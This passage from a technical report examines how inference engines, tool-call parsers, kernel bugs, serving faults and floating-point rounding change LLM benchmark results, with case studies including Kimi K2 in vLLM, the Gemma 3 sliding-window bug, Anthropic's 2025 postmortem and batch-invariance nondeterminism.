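The remaining errors occurred in conversations that already contained tool calls. A message that only calls a tool has no text, so its content field is an empty string. vLLM converted that string into a list with one empty text item. The template was written for a string, so it printed the list into the prompt as `[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]`, just before the earlier tool call.

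The third problem was that vLLM discarded some of Kimi's tool calls, which were still visible in the raw output. Kimi's call IDs should look like `functions.search:2`, but the model sometimes wrote `search:2`. vLLM's parser split the ID at the full stop to find the tool's name, and if there was no full stop, it discarded the whole call. The model was probably imitating IDs in the conversation history that came from another system. Moonshot's API avoids this by renaming old IDs before the model reads them.

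Moonshot changed the tokeniser's configuration to declare the missing option and made the template accept both strings and lists. The engineer also proposed changes to vLLM, including a more tolerant parser. Moonshot recommended that users rename the IDs in the history, as its own API does. Correcting the rest of the prompt also reduced the number of malformed IDs the model wrote.

The results table in vLLM's post lists 1,007 successful calls and 318 schema errors after the fixes, while the text gives 971 and 316. The figures may come from different runs. Either way, vLLM produced 75% to 78% as many successful calls as Moonshot's API. By the table's count, the model now attempted 1,325 calls, slightly more than on Moonshot's API, so the remaining gap came from invalid calls rather than missing ones. Invalid calls had doubled from 12% to 24% of attempted calls.

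Many of these calls named a tool that the current request did not offer, such as an image generator from earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's API prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which vLLM lacked at the time. Moonshot's score therefore reflects both the weights and the Enforcer, and it is debatable whether the Enforcer should count as part of the model.

### What constrained decoding can guarantee

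The Enforcer uses constrained decoding, which restricts the model to output that fits a grammar. Before each token, the engine works out which tokens the grammar allows. It then applies the usual probability formula to those tokens only and gives every other token probability zero. If the grammar lists the available tools, the model cannot name any other. In Tang and Zheng's test, each of the nine local models produced a valid call in all 8 attempts under such a constraint, including the models that had done worst without it.

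The guarantee covers only the form of the call, and only if the output finishes before the length limit. The model can still choose the wrong tool, fill in the wrong city or call a tool when it should answer directly. Verma measured these abilities separately on BFCL, with and without a schema constraint.

| Model | Valid format (%) | Valid format, constrained (%) | Correct call (%) | Correct call, constrained (%) | Rightly made no call (%) |
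|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5 | 100.0 | 52.0 | 57.5 | 91.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 55.5 | 55.5 | 79.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 54.5 | 54.5 | 46.0 |

Llama and Mistral already wrote valid calls, so the constraint changed nothing. Qwen3's valid-format rate rose by 15.5 points but its rate of correct calls rose by only 5.5, probably because some calls had been correct except for their format. Mistral chose correct calls about as often as Llama, but it called a tool in more than half of the cases where none was suitable (last column).

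A parser that can't read a model's tool calls can raise the model's score as well as lower it. Verma left out a fourth model because the scorer's parser could not read its call format. The parser missed that model's calls, so the model got the highest score of all, 97.5%, for correctly making no call.

Constrained decoding can make the content of an answer worse. Verma also asked models to answer 200 GSM8K questions in JSON, first by instruction alone and then with a grammar. With the grammar, accuracy fell slightly for Qwen3-8B, from 95.1% to 93.9%, but much further for Llama 3.1 8B, from 80.5% to 55.2%. One plausible reason is that the grammar blocks the tokens the model would normally use for its working. Generation took 1.05 to 1.27 times as long with the grammar.

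A constraint helped the same Llama model in Wang and Sang's programming test. In 22 of 100 problems, the model tried to call the function it was supposed to write, rather than the tool for running tests. vLLM's strict mode, which rules out calls to undeclared tools, eliminated these errors and raised the number of solved problems from 44 to 61. Whether a constraint helps depends on what it rules out, so scores with and without constrained decoding are not directly comparable.

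A grammar constraint can also hide an error. Woo and colleagues found a case where Qwen3-32B was copying a file path and assigned the highest probability to a special token instead of the Korean character that came next. Their own engine allowed the special token, which cut off the call. llama.cpp's grammar kept the call well formed, but the path was missing the character. That call would pass any format check but fail to find the file.

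Forcing a tool call on every turn creates a different problem, because the model cannot signal that it has finished. In Tang and Zheng's longer tests, weak models looped for hundreds of turns, and one had reached 869 turns when they stopped it. The software that enforces the constraint can also fail. In *tool_choice*, paolovic reports that GLM-5.2 on vLLM 0.24.0 returned an error or hung indefinitely when a request required a tool call with reasoning switched off. The same request worked when the tool call was optional.

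### What the standard API format leaves out

Most engines and providers copy the format of OpenAI's Chat Completions API. Some newer models learned richer formats in training, and converting between the two can lose information. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, use a format called Harmony, which puts reasoning, tool calls and the final answer in separate channels.

*In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) tried to reproduce OpenAI's results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. OpenAI had published 62.4% for gpt-oss-120b, but the benchmark's public leaderboard showed 26% with a general-purpose agent program. The leaderboard logs contained 860 calls to `apply_patch`, a file-editing tool that the program had not defined. The model had evidently learned to use this tool in training, although the calls looked like hallucinations.

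For the smaller gpt-oss-20b, Mavrin defined the tools the model tended to call and wrote an agent program that kept the whole conversation in Harmony. The model scored 60.4%, against OpenAI's 60.7%. With less reasoning, it scored 53.3%, against 53.2%. vLLM ran the model in both tests, so the engine's calculations did not prevent it from coming close to OpenAI's scores. But Mavrin introduced the tools and the format together, so the final scores don't show how much each contributed.

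Chat Completions also has no standard field for sending a model's earlier reasoning back to it. Suppose a customer-service model works out that a refund depends on two conditions, then calls a tool to check one of them. If the client sends back only the call and its result, the model has to work out the second condition again and may fail to do so.

MiniMax (2025) measured this loss for its M2 model, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls. On Tau^2, a later version of tau-bench, M2 scored 87 when the client kept the model's earlier reasoning and 64 when the client dropped it. The differences on the other benchmarks were smaller.

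| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau^2 | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

The research group Epoch AI describes the 23 points as the difference between MiniMax's own API and the standard Chat Completions format. MiniMax reported a slightly different comparison, between runs that kept the model's reasoning and runs that dropped it. The distinction matters because the Chat Completions format can be extended to keep the reasoning. MiniMax's OpenAI-compatible API returns it in an extra field, `reasoning_details`, and the client only has to send it back. MiniMax sells access to that API and has an interest in the result, but the explanation is sound, and an evaluator can check it by running the same tasks with and without the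 reasoning.

### How small losses add up

An agent may need dozens of tool calls to finish one task. If the engine loses each call with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that it loses none of n calls is (1 − q)ⁿ. An engine that loses 2% of calls would therefore get through only about 36% of 50-call tasks without losing one (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). Raising that share to 90% would require a loss rate of about 0.2% per call.

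An agent can still complete the task after a lost call if it tries again, but models often recover badly. Woo and colleagues gave six open models a temporary tool error that a retry would have fixed. Five repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never did.

A parser error can be harder for a model to recover from than a failed tool, because the error message misdescribes what the model wrote. *AgentLens* (2026), a study of coding agents, gave Kimi K2.6 a mean tool-call score of 0.24 and traced the low score to a parser bug at OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosting companies. In 15 of 21 reviews, the agent responded to the parser's error messages by sending nearly the same malformed call again. Some attempts added nesting, although the parser required less of it.

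*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) gives an idea of how much parsing errors can lower a score in total. Its first run of gpt-oss-120b on SWE-bench Verified scored 42%, although OpenAI had reported about 62%. At high temperatures, faulty parsing of the Harmony format produced calls to tools that did not exist and calls with no arguments. The agent program fed these back to the model, which then spent later turns repairing calls it had originally written correctly. Fixing the parsing raised the score to 64.64%.

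## Faulty model code, kernels and serving systems

Bugs in the model's code, in a kernel or in the servers around the engine change which tokens the model produces, so the raw output looks like it came from a weaker model. When a parser loses a tool call, by contrast, an engineer can still find the call in the raw output.

### Why ordinary tests miss silent errors

Gu and colleagues define a silent error as one in which the engine accepts a request and returns a response without an error message, but output quality has fallen. Some silent errors produce gibberish, while others produce fluent text that is wrong more often than it should be.

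A normal software test, such as one for a function that sorts a list, compares the code's output with an answer the programmer knows to be right. Such an answer is hard to specify for a language model, because the model can answer the same question correctly in many wordings and nobody can work out by hand what the thousands of numbers leaving a layer should be. It is much easier to test that the server starts, that an array has the right shape and that the response is valid JSON, but the Gemma 3 answer of $100 would pass all of these tests.

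Many silent errors also appear only under particular conditions. Gu and colleagues considered 36 bugs in model code and kernels for a set of reproducible cases, but could include only 12. Of the other 24, seven needed specific hardware, nine involved models too large for the team's machines, and four depended on features their tool did not support. The last four needed an old engine version, or a very specific text length or number of simultaneous requests.

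Splitting a model over several GPUs can also expose faults. In SGLang, Qwen3.5-4B produced garbled text when the engine divided each layer between two GPUs, because one part of the code passed the wrong arguments to another. A developer testing on a single GPU would probably have seen nothing wrong.

### What two studies of engine bugs found

Gu and colleagues collected 90 silent errors from the public bug reports of vLLM (48) and SGLang (42), and analysed the 70 that developers had closed. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was an accuracy regression, in which the text looked normal but the benchmark score was lower. Other symptoms included gibberish, endless repetition and different answers to identical inputs.

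The causes were spread across the whole engine. The examples in the table are bugs of each kind from the same paper.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framework code | 30.6% | vLLM recorded a sequence of GPU operations for faster replay, and the speech model Whisper gave incorrect output |
| Model code | 25.5% | A normalisation step in vLLM's Llama 4 code used the wrong dimensions, which lowered accuracy on several GPUs |
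| Kernels | 24.5% | Numbers overflowed in a vLLM kernel for 4-bit weights, which lowered Qwen3's accuracy |
| Numerical precision | 19.4% | vLLM kept a running total in a 16-bit format for the embedding model e5-mistral, and the errors accumulated |

A precision problem can become serious when a running total is kept in bf16. This 16-bit format keeps only eight significant binary digits, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and a total that grows by one at a time would stop there.

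The percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 98 labels but not out of 70 bugs, so some bugs probably had more than one cause. Gu and colleagues searched for bug reports with words such as "accuracy", "inconsistent" and "garbage", which favours some symptoms over others and so affects the share of accuracy regressions.

*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* covers a wider range of bugs and engines. It classifies 929 bugs reported up to December 2024, including 124 from llama.cpp and 290 from vLLM. The rest are from DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM.

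| Symptom | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 603 | 65% |
| Unexpected output | 122 | 13% |
| Feature failure | 107 | 11% |
| Abnormal speed or resource use | 53 | 6% |
| Hang | 35 | 4% |
| Silent error | 12 | 1% |

This study uses the term "silent errors" only for internal faults that the engine doesn't detect, such as a conversion tool writing a bad model file without a warning. Most of the bugs that Gu and colleagues studied would count here as unexpected output, so the 1% figure does not mean that silent errors in their sense are rare.

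The study sorts 102 of the bugs with unexpected output by what was wrong with the text. It was garbled in 37 cases, incoherent in 20, inconsistent between runs or systems in 17, too short or too long in 15, and repetitive in 13. No category covers fluent text that scores worse on a benchmark, the symptom that Gu and colleagues found most often. This is probably because anyone can spot garbled text in a single reply, but noticing a lower score requires running a benchmark and knowing what the result should be. Both studies rely on reported bugs, so they probably undercount the subtle ones.

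Wrong answers and crashes also tend to have different causes. Problems with the environment, such as an incompatible chip or library version, made up 29% of causes overall but about 10% of the causes of unexpected output. Errors in the engine's own functions, such as a badly implemented algorithm, caused about 61% of unexpected output. An engine that installs and runs without trouble can therefore still have bugs that lower scores.

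### The Gemma 3 attention bug, step by step

In ordinary attention, the current token can draw on every earlier token. Sliding-window attention limits it to the most recent W tokens, including itself. With a window of 4, the tenth token can draw only on tokens 7 to 10. In a long text, the window may therefore exclude earlier tokens that are important to the current one.

Gemma 3 combines the two. Five out of every six layers use a sliding window, and the sixth uses the whole text. One version of vLLM's code for the model numbers the layers from 0 and expresses the rule as a remainder:

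layer i uses the window if (i + 1) mod 6 ≠ 0

Layers 0 to 4 therefore have a window, layer 5 does not, and the pattern repeats from layer 6. A later version of vLLM instead reads each layer's type from a list in the model's configuration.

vLLM mistakenly applied the window to all the layers. Every sixth layer ran with its trained weights but left the older tokens out of its attention calculation. The remaining attention weights added up to 1 and the output had the right shape, so the calculation raised no error. Information from the start of a long text could reach the end only by passing from token to token through several layers. Losing the BOS token, which many models use as an attention sink, may have added to the damage.

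Accuracy on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model chooses the most plausible ending for a short passage, was nearly 30% lower than with Transformers. Gu and colleagues don't specify whether they mean percentage points or a share of the Transformers score.

It is less clear why the bug affected the sandwich problem. A sliding window makes no difference until the text is longer than the window. Even in the smallest Gemma 3 model the window is 512 tokens, and the question has only about 40 words. The benchmark program may have pushed the prompt past the window by putting several worked examples before the question, as is common for GSM8K. If so, a quick test with the question alone might have given the right answer and led the developer to wrongly conclude that the engine was not at fault.

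According to Gu and colleagues, the developers took three months to find the cause and spent much of that time pursuing wrong explanations. The low HellaSwag score did little to help them locate the fault, since almost any part of the engine could have caused it.

### Window errors in SGLang, llama.cpp and ExecuTorch

Other engines also had trouble with sliding-window attention. SGLang set the size of Gemma 3's window incorrectly, and the model produced garbage. IgorSwat reported in *Sliding window issues in Gemma models* that Gemma 3 270M had a similar problem in ExecuTorch, an engine for phones and other small devices. The model began to produce malformed text only when it reached its window limit of 512 tokens, so a shorter test would have missed the problem.

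llama.cpp's error was in the script that converts models to GGUF files. The script read the configuration of EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns text into vectors for search, through a Transformers class. That class changes the window value when it loads the configuration, so the value the script received could differ from the developer's own. llama.cpp's *convert : force setting sliding_window from original config* corrected this by reading the number directly from the model's original configuration file. The case is a good example of how the reference implementation can mislead another engine without being wrong itself: Transformers adjusted the number for its own code, which llama.cpp doesn't use.

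*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* describes another llama.cpp fault, in which the converter converted a broken model file to GGUF without issuing a warning.

An early tokenisation bug in llama.cpp had a similar effect at a different stage. The tokeniser split strings such as "china" into the wrong tokens, so the model received the right letters but in a sequence it had rarely or never seen in training.

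### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

Customers of a closed service cannot inspect the engine, so they depend on the company to explain what went wrong. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, gives an unusually detailed account of three separate faults that overlapped in August and early September. Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and each type of chip needs its own optimised code.

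| Fault | Models affected | Start | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | From 4 September |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | By 2 September |
| Faulty choice of candidate tokens | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 25–26 August | 4–12 September |

The routing fault sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming context window of one million tokens. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted during this period.

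The fault affected some users repeatedly while others noticed nothing, because a user whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to have follow-up requests sent there too. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Two evaluators who tested "Sonnet 4" on the same day could therefore have honestly reached different conclusions.

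A misconfiguration of the TPU servers caused the corrupted output. An optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as a Thai word in an English answer or an obvious syntax error in a program. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison calculated from Anthropic's first notice that Opus 4.1 had this problem for 56.5 hours. He considered the case notable because complaints about declining models are often unfounded.

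#### The top-k fault

The third fault, which had a longer history, sometimes removed the most probable token from the list of candidates. Before sampling a token, Claude's software sorts the candidates by probability and discards the unlikely ones. The models compute these probabilities in the 16-bit format bf16, but the TPU's vector processor works natively with 32-bit numbers. The compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, therefore ran some of the steps at 32 bits to save time. Steps that should have identified the same token as most probable then sometimes gave different results.

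As a simplified example, suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.4010, which bf16 rounds to about 0.4004. If one step finds the maximum at 32 bits and a second step keeps only tokens whose bf16 probability is at least that high, the second step discards the most likely token because 0.4004 is less than 0.4010.

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the top token sometimes went missing even at temperature 0, and added a workaround. In August 2025, they rewrote the sampling code to remove the precision mismatch, and took out the workaround because they believed it was no longer needed.

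The workaround had also been hiding a different bug. The software found the most probable tokens with approximate top-k, an operation that gains speed by allowing small errors among the least likely candidates. With some batch sizes and model set-ups, a compiler fault could make it return an entirely wrong list. The bug also depended on which operations ran before or after top-k and whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

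Anthropic confirmed the bug for Haiku 3.5 and found user reports about Opus 3 that matched it. Its engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but they undid the change there too as a precaution. They then switched to an exact version of top-k, which had become fast enough to use, and ran some additional operations in 32-bit precision.

#### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults

Anthropic tests changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases them to a small group of users first. These checks missed the three faults. Anthropic says this was partly because it relied too much on noisy evaluations and because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a stray Thai word may not change the final answer to a maths problem.

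The low share of affected requests is also a good explanation. At a rate of 0.8%, only one or two of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions would go to the wrong servers in each run. Even if the model got both wrong, the score would fall by about one percentage point.

A benchmark can detect a routing fault only if its requests pass through the same routing as those of real users. For this reason, Anthropic announced that it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. User reports had led it to investigate, although it did not at first connect the increase in complaints on 29 August with the routine change it had made that day. Its privacy rules also slowed the investigation, because they limit when engineers can read users' conversations, including those that would have shown the problem.

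Using three types of chip made all of this harder. Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind quoted by InfoQ (2025), said that keeping a model strictly equivalent across them was "a whole other level" of difficulty.

### Postmortems from 2026

Complaints about Claude Code increased again in the spring of 2026, but this time the inference engine was working correctly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes in the software around the model. One, in March, lowered the default reasoning effort, which makes the model think less before it answers. Another, in April, told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final replies. In broader tests run later, this instruction lowered one evaluation's results by 3% for two models.

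The remaining change was a bug. When a user came back to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to save money. Instead, it did so on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made earlier decisions, so it became forgetful and repetitive. MiniMax's M2 lost 23 points on a customer-service benchmark when the client dropped its reasoning in a similar way.

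This bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find it. According to InfoQ (2026), staff were using different builds of Claude Code from the public, and the evaluations were too narrow to detect the 3% drop caused by the new instruction. Stella Laurenzo independently found signs in 6,852 session files that Claude had begun to edit code sooner, after less research. Such logs can show that an agent's behaviour has changed, but not whether the weights, the engine or the surrounding software caused it.

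A case at the Chinese company Zhipu AI did involve the inference engine. Users of its GLM-5 models reported garbled text, repetition and rare characters in long coding tasks, but the engineers could not reproduce these errors in a normal test environment. According to openclaweco's *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a summary of the company's own account, the errors appeared only when the engineers imitated the live system and increased the load, and even then in only 3 to 5 of every 10,000 requests.

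The main cause was a conflict over the KV cache. Zhipu processed the prompt (prefill) and generated the answer (decoding) in separate stages. The prefill stage wrote its keys and values into memory that the decoding stage would use. If a request ended early, the decoding stage could release its section of memory and give it to a new request while the prefill stage was still writing to it. The model then answered the new request using keys and values from someone else's prompt. Zhipu's engineers made the decoding stage wait for confirmation that all writing had finished before it released the memory. They fixed a second timing error that let the calculation start before the engine had finished loading stored cache data.

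The summary gives error rates of more than 0.001% before the main fix and less than 0.0003% after it. These are far lower than 3 to 5 in 10,000 (0.03% to 0.05%). The higher rate may come from the stress test and the lower ones from normal traffic, but this is a guess. It matters more to evaluators that the fault depended on load, because an evaluation that sends one request at a time to an otherwise idle server would be very unlikely to reveal it.

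Zhipu also found a way to detect some of the bad answers during generation. In speculative decoding, a fast method proposes several tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. The main model accepted unusually few proposals when the cache was wrong, and almost all of them when it got stuck in repetition. The engine now stops generating an answer if the acceptance rate becomes extremely low or high.

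OpenAI disclosed much less about a similar episode in May 2026. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads its Codex coding agent, announced that his team had fixed two issues that could explain about 48 hours of worse performance from GPT-5.5. According to aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, OpenAI did not publish a postmortem or say what the issues were. Anyone who benchmarked GPT-5.5 in Codex on those days had no way to tell whether the results were affected.

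### Why new models are served worst

A new model is most likely to run badly in the first weeks after its release, mainly because its code in each engine is new. Most people also test the model and form an opinion of it in those weeks. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* attributes 65 bugs to models that the engine did not support or did not load correctly. Users find many of the remaining mistakes only after the release.

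New models also tend to have features that the engine's developers have not dealt with before, such as Gemma 3's mixture of windowed and full attention. Llama 4, another example, produced garbage in SGLang because the engine did not fully support running the model with a paged KV cache. Even after the basic version works, developers still have many combinations of chips, quantisation formats and numbers of GPUs to check. Large models are also harder to test because few volunteers have the hardware to run them.

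A low score is also harder to recognise as the result of a bug when the model is new. If an engine update lowered Llama 3.1's GSM8K score by ten points, many people would notice, because they know roughly what the model can do. For a new model, the only figures are usually the developer's own, so if the first independent results are lower, readers may assume that the developer exaggerated when the engine is actually at fault.

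Fixes can change results a great deal. Corrections to the prompt raised Kimi K2's successful tool calls in vLLM from 218 to about 1,000, so a tool-use score from the earlier setup would have been badly out of date even though the weights had not changed.

Early cooperation between the model's developer and the engine's developers can prevent some of these problems. Google's DiffusionGemma needed more adaptation than usual because it refines whole blocks of text in several passes instead of producing one token after another. It also uses attention that looks both forwards and backwards, which vLLM's standard text generation procedure was not designed for. The vLLM and Google DeepMind teams presented the integration together in vLLM's *DiffusionGemma* (2026) and reported that it matched the accuracy of the Transformers version. That result applies only to vLLM, because other engines use separate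 implementations, which may have had less preparation and testing.

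## Rounding differences between correct kernels

Two bug-free engines can answer the same prompt differently because they add the same numbers in a different order. Computers round after every step, so the order can change the result. Evaluators need to know whether these rounding differences make a model worse or only make its scores less repeatable.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He, gives an extreme example of what this does to addition:

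(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. In the usual 64-bit format, the numbers a computer can store near 1e20 are 16,384 apart. The sum of 1e20 and 0.1 therefore rounds to 1e20, and the subtraction leaves 0. In the second line the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 is kept.

The sums in a language model are rarely so lopsided, but engines usually calculate them in less precise formats. In bf16, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so adding 1 rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 rounds down to 1 again. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

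Each output value of a layer is a sum of thousands of products, which the kernel splits among the GPU's cores in a way that programmers choose for speed. Different splits lead to different rounding, and none of them is the right one. Pape and colleagues compared the output of every layer between engines and found that small discrepancies built up from one layer to the next, with no single layer causing the differences.

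### How a near tie becomes a different answer

Most rounding differences have no visible effect, because the top token is well ahead of the others. They can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model answered the same question twice with greedy decoding. At one position in the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second run, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the engine picked "have" instead.

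A lead of almost six percentage points corresponds to a logit difference of only ln(49.75/43.91) ≈ 0.125, which is the spacing between adjacent bf16 values from 16 to 32. If the logits were in that range, changing one of them by a single rounding step could have erased the lead.

From that token on, the two runs continue different texts, and the differences are no longer small. He asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then split at Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. Later splits of the same kind produced the rest of the 80 versions.

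### Server load and batch invariance

He argues that thread timing, which many engineers blame for this, is mostly not the cause in language models. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and if a kernel adds up their results in the order in which they finish, that order can change from run to run. Some kernels work this way, but a normal forward pass doesn't use them. When he multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

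The batch size does change. Suppose a kernel must add 100 numbers for each request. In a large batch, there are enough requests to give each one its own core, which adds the 100 numbers one after another. In a small batch, this would leave most cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum into five groups of 20 and then combine the subtotals. Both methods are correct, but they round differently.

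A kernel is batch-invariant if a request gets exactly the same result whatever the size of the batch. The fastest kernels for matrix multiplication, attention and normalisation generally don't have this property. The batch size depends on how many other requests the server is handling, which the user can't see or control. The server is deterministic in the narrow sense that the same set of simultaneous requests would produce the same outputs, but the answers a single user gets to the same prompt vary with the load. This also applies to servers that use CPUs or TPUs.

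He tested the argument by replacing the kernels in vLLM with batch-invariant ones, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. This is strong evidence for the argument on that model and setup.

Pape and colleagues' results partly support him. They sent one request at a time, so that other requests couldn't affect the results, and repeated each benchmark with twelve random seeds. SGLang and Ollama gave the same score all twelve times, for every model, on GPQA Diamond, GSM8K and LiveCodeBench. But vLLM's GPQA Diamond score for one 30-billion-parameter reasoning model varied by ±2.56 points around its average, and LMDeploy's scores also varied for the larger models. Load is probably the main reason that temperature 0 is not repeatable, but not the only one, since these scores varied without requests from other users.

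The effect of batch size is also irregular. Verma sent Qwen3-8B one prompt by itself, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and among 128 mixed requests. Only the batch of 8 gave a different answer, which diverged at token 58. When he repeated the series five times, every answer was the same. Getting the same text back from a few runs of one prompt therefore does not show that the server is deterministic.

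### Precision and hardware

Yuan and colleagues measured how much scores depend on the hardware and the number format. They ran four models in vLLM with greedy decoding under every combination of two GPU types (L40S and A100), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across these twelve setups, in percentage points. AIME 2024 has 30 competition maths problems and MATH500 has 500.

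| Model | bf16, AIME | bf16, MATH500 | FP16, AIME | FP16, MATH500 | FP32, AIME | FP32, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 9.15 | 1.04 | 5.74 | 1.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 4.60 | 1.59 | 6.00 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.92 | 0.94 | 1.30 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.13 |

FP16 and bf16 both take 16 bits, but FP16 has three more binary digits of precision. FP32 has sixteen more than bf16. Scores generally varied less with more digits, and in FP32 the variation almost disappeared.

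The figure of 9.15 is high in large part because AIME has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. If a model had an even chance of solving each problem, luck alone would give its score a standard deviation of 9.1 points. The score of the model with the 9.15 figure varied by about one point on MATH500, which has 500 problems.

The text changed far more often than the score. For the DeepSeek Qwen model in BF16, more than 90% of the MATH500 problems got at least two different answer texts across the twelve setups, compared with 2.2% in FP32. The length of its AIME answers varied even more, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. This may be because the model tends to repeat itself under greedy decoding, so a single changed token might determine whether it finishes or continues to the 32,768-token limit.

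Running everything in FP32 takes about twice as much memory and time as bf16. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts each layer's weights to 32 bits just before using them. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and its answers diverged on fewer than 3.4% of problems.

Changing the type of GPU seems to affect scores less on a large benchmark. When Pape and colleagues repeated their GSM8K test on L40 cards instead of an H100, the scores with Transformers fell by 0.30 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.46 points for the DeepSeek model.

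Differences in the prompt can look like hardware drift. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.2's chat template writes the current date into the prompt, so when a test ran past midnight, some GPUs received a different prompt from others. This raised the share of prompts with different answers by up to 37.6 percentage points in tests that would otherwise have shown no divergence. All the experiments reported in the paper use a fixed date.

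### Attention backends, prefix caches and mixture-of-experts models

Changing a single option can also change the text, even with the same hardware, engine and weights. vLLM offers several attention kernels, which it calls backends, that all calculate the same formula but divide the work differently. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on 256 GSM8K questions with two of these backends, FlashAttention and FlashInfer, using greedy decoding and a cap of 512 tokens. The text differed on 55.1% of the questions.

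Verma also reran the test without changing the backend, and only 0.86% of the texts changed, so switching backends caused nearly all of the difference. With a cap of 256 tokens, the switch changed 52.0% of Qwen3-8B's answers, 43.0% of Mistral 7B's and 39.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's.

Accuracy at the higher cap was 90.2% with FlashAttention and 92.6% with FlashInfer, a gap of six questions out of 256. Verma rightly doesn't conclude that FlashInfer is better, since showing that would take repeated tests on more than one benchmark.

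Prefix caching, the reuse of stored keys and values between requests that share an opening, can also alter the rounding. Horace He explains why with the example of an attention kernel that processes tokens in blocks of 32. It handles 128 new tokens as four full blocks. If 80 of those tokens are already in the cache and the kernel processes the other 48 separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the rest. The kernel then adds up the same 128 tokens in five blocks instead of four, which can change the rounding.

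In Verma's tests, turning on prefix caching changed the output for 51.5% of prompts with Qwen3-8B, 41.5% with Llama 3.1 8B and 30.0% with Mistral 7B. Few operators will want to turn it off, though, because it made requests 5.4 to 8.3 times faster when 40 of them shared an opening of about 3,000 tokens.

Mixture-of-experts models may be especially sensitive to rounding differences. Their layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. If the router scores two experts almost equally, a rounding difference could send the token to a different expert, which would change the calculation much more than the rounding itself did.

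The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Verma repeated his batch-size test five times on four models and counted the different answers to the same prompt. The mixture-of-experts models gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B gave an average of 3.8 and two different answers, respectively. Of the ordinary models, Qwen3-8B gave one, but Qwen3-14B also gave two. Verma didn't record which experts the routers chose. In Pape and colleagues' repeated runs, the larger models whose scores varied were also mixture-of-experts models, which fits the explanation.

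### Whether drift lowers scores

Rounding drift should correct about as many answers as it spoils. When two tokens are nearly tied, rounding is as likely to select the one that leads to a right answer as the one that leads to a wrong answer. A fault such as an unwanted BOS token is different because it mostly pushes answers in one direction.

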